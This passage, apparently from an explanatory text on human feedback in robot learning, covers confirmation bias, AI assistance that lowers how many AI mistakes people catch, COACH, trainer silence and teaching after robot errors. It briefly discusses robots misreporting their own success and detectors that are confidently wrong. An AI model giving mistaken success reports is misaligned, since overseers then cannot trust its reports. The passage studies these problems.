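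Evidence does not always help people recognise a wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched a language model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment with 192 people, reading arguments for both possible answers did not help overall, although it improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Knowing the model's answer beforehand may lead people to look for support for it.

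Aids to judgement can also lead people to make the same errors, when their errors would otherwise be independent. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. One assistant offered up to three possible answers with reasons. The other divided the question into parts and filled in most of the answers.

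| | No help | Possible answers | Divided question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 36.7% or 36.2% | 20.6% | 21.8% |

(The two unaided figures in the last row differ because the two assistants used different AI models, which failed on different questions.) Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the drop. But the drop is large, and it fits what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people a verdict.

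A robot that reports its own success can spread its errors in the same way, because everyone who reads a mistaken report gets the same wrong idea. Showing the owner a picture of the object before giving any conclusion would be safer.

Another option is to let a program judge the easy attempts and ask a person about the rest. Jain and colleagues' program was right 87.7% of the time on its own. Having people judge the 280 sentences it was least certain about raised this to 89.3%, and also showing them the evidence raised it to 91.3%. But when Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 percentage points worse on average than the better of the person and the AI. The method works only if the program is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. A success detector that uses Robot D's camera could be confidently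 wrong about exactly the failures that fool people.

### Praise that depends on progress

A person can see everything and still give feedback that a computer misreads. Suppose a robot that usually drops mugs sets one down near the edge of a table, and its owner presses "good". A week later, when the robot usually puts mugs in the middle, she presses "bad" for the same action. A computer that treats both answers as measurements of one fixed value will average them to zero.

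MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people training a virtual dog did change their feedback in this way. Their method, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), treats each piece of feedback as an advantage, a sign that an action was better or worse than the learner's usual behaviour. The update is

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

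where θ contains the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size and f is the feedback. The last part is the direction that makes action a more likely in situation s. The owner's early praise makes the robot more likely to put mugs near the edge, which is an improvement on dropping them. Her later criticism makes it less likely, which is again an improvement. COACH does not need the two answers to agree.

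COACH is closer to how four of Pepper's teachers rated each swing, which was against the one before. But the previous swing may have been unusually good or bad, so comparing with it is not quite the same as comparing with Pepper's usual performance.

### What silence means

People often give no feedback. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues asked people to use reward and punishment buttons to train a virtual dog to chase rats. Some trainers used both buttons regularly. Others mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, and a few did the reverse.

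Their model uses three numbers: the chance ε that a trainer misjudges an action, the chance μ⁺ that she stays silent when she thinks it was right, and the chance μ⁻ that she stays silent when she thinks it was wrong. The probability of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a mistake

Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions and mostly gives rewards. She stays silent after 10% of the actions she thinks are correct (μ⁺ = 0.1) and 90% of those she thinks are mistakes (μ⁻ = 0.9). She is therefore silent after 14% of the actions that are actually correct and 86% of the actual mistakes, so her silence is about six-to-one evidence of a mistake. If the two rates are swapped, so that she mostly punishes, silence is equally strong evidence of a correct action. If both rates are 0.1, silence is not evidence either way.

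In the first two experiments, trainers mostly gave only rewards in 125 sessions, used both buttons in 93, mostly gave only punishments in 6 and rarely gave either in 3. Some of them came from online dog-training groups, where people commonly reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. Paid online workers used both buttons much more often, in 151 of 178 sessions with a dog on the screen and 188 of 213 with a robot. The meaning of giving no feedback therefore depends on the trainer, and a default setting that suits one group may lead the robot to misinterpret another group's silence.

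APPLE could reasonably count silence as approval because its rater had no way to praise the robot. If the rater also had a button for good driving, counting silence as approval could teach the robot to repeat mistakes that a trainer who only gives praise was deliberately ignoring. TAMER learns nothing from silence, which is safer but wastes information when the trainer is consistent.

### Feedback after an error

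The kind of feedback people choose can be informative. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, showed people six videos of a robot arm preparing a salad. The robot made a mistake in four of them, such as dropping onion outside the bowl or adding dishwasher pods. Participants marked the part of the video their feedback applied to.

One group of 32 people could either judge the movement as good or bad or give an instruction such as "move to left". They tended to judge after successes and instruct after errors. They also marked shorter stretches of movement after errors, and even shorter ones when they considered the error more serious. A robot could use those marks to assign credit over time without having to guess how long a trainer takes to react.

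Another 30 people typed whatever they liked. They wrote more after errors, but the marked stretches were only slightly shorter, and many comments described the failure without explaining it. Some encouraged the robot, for example with "you'll get it next time" after it failed to pick up the tomatoes. A program that rated comments only by their tone could mistake that for approval of the failed grasp.

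The dishwasher pods were an exception to the preference for instructions, as more people simply judged that attempt than judged the other failures. One participant distinguished a fault in what the robot knew from a fault in how it moved, explaining that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". A series of movement commands would therefore not have taught the robot much. Whether someone judges or instructs is only a weak clue to which component is faulty, but an interface could offer "it chose the wrong thing" and "it moved badly" as separate answers.
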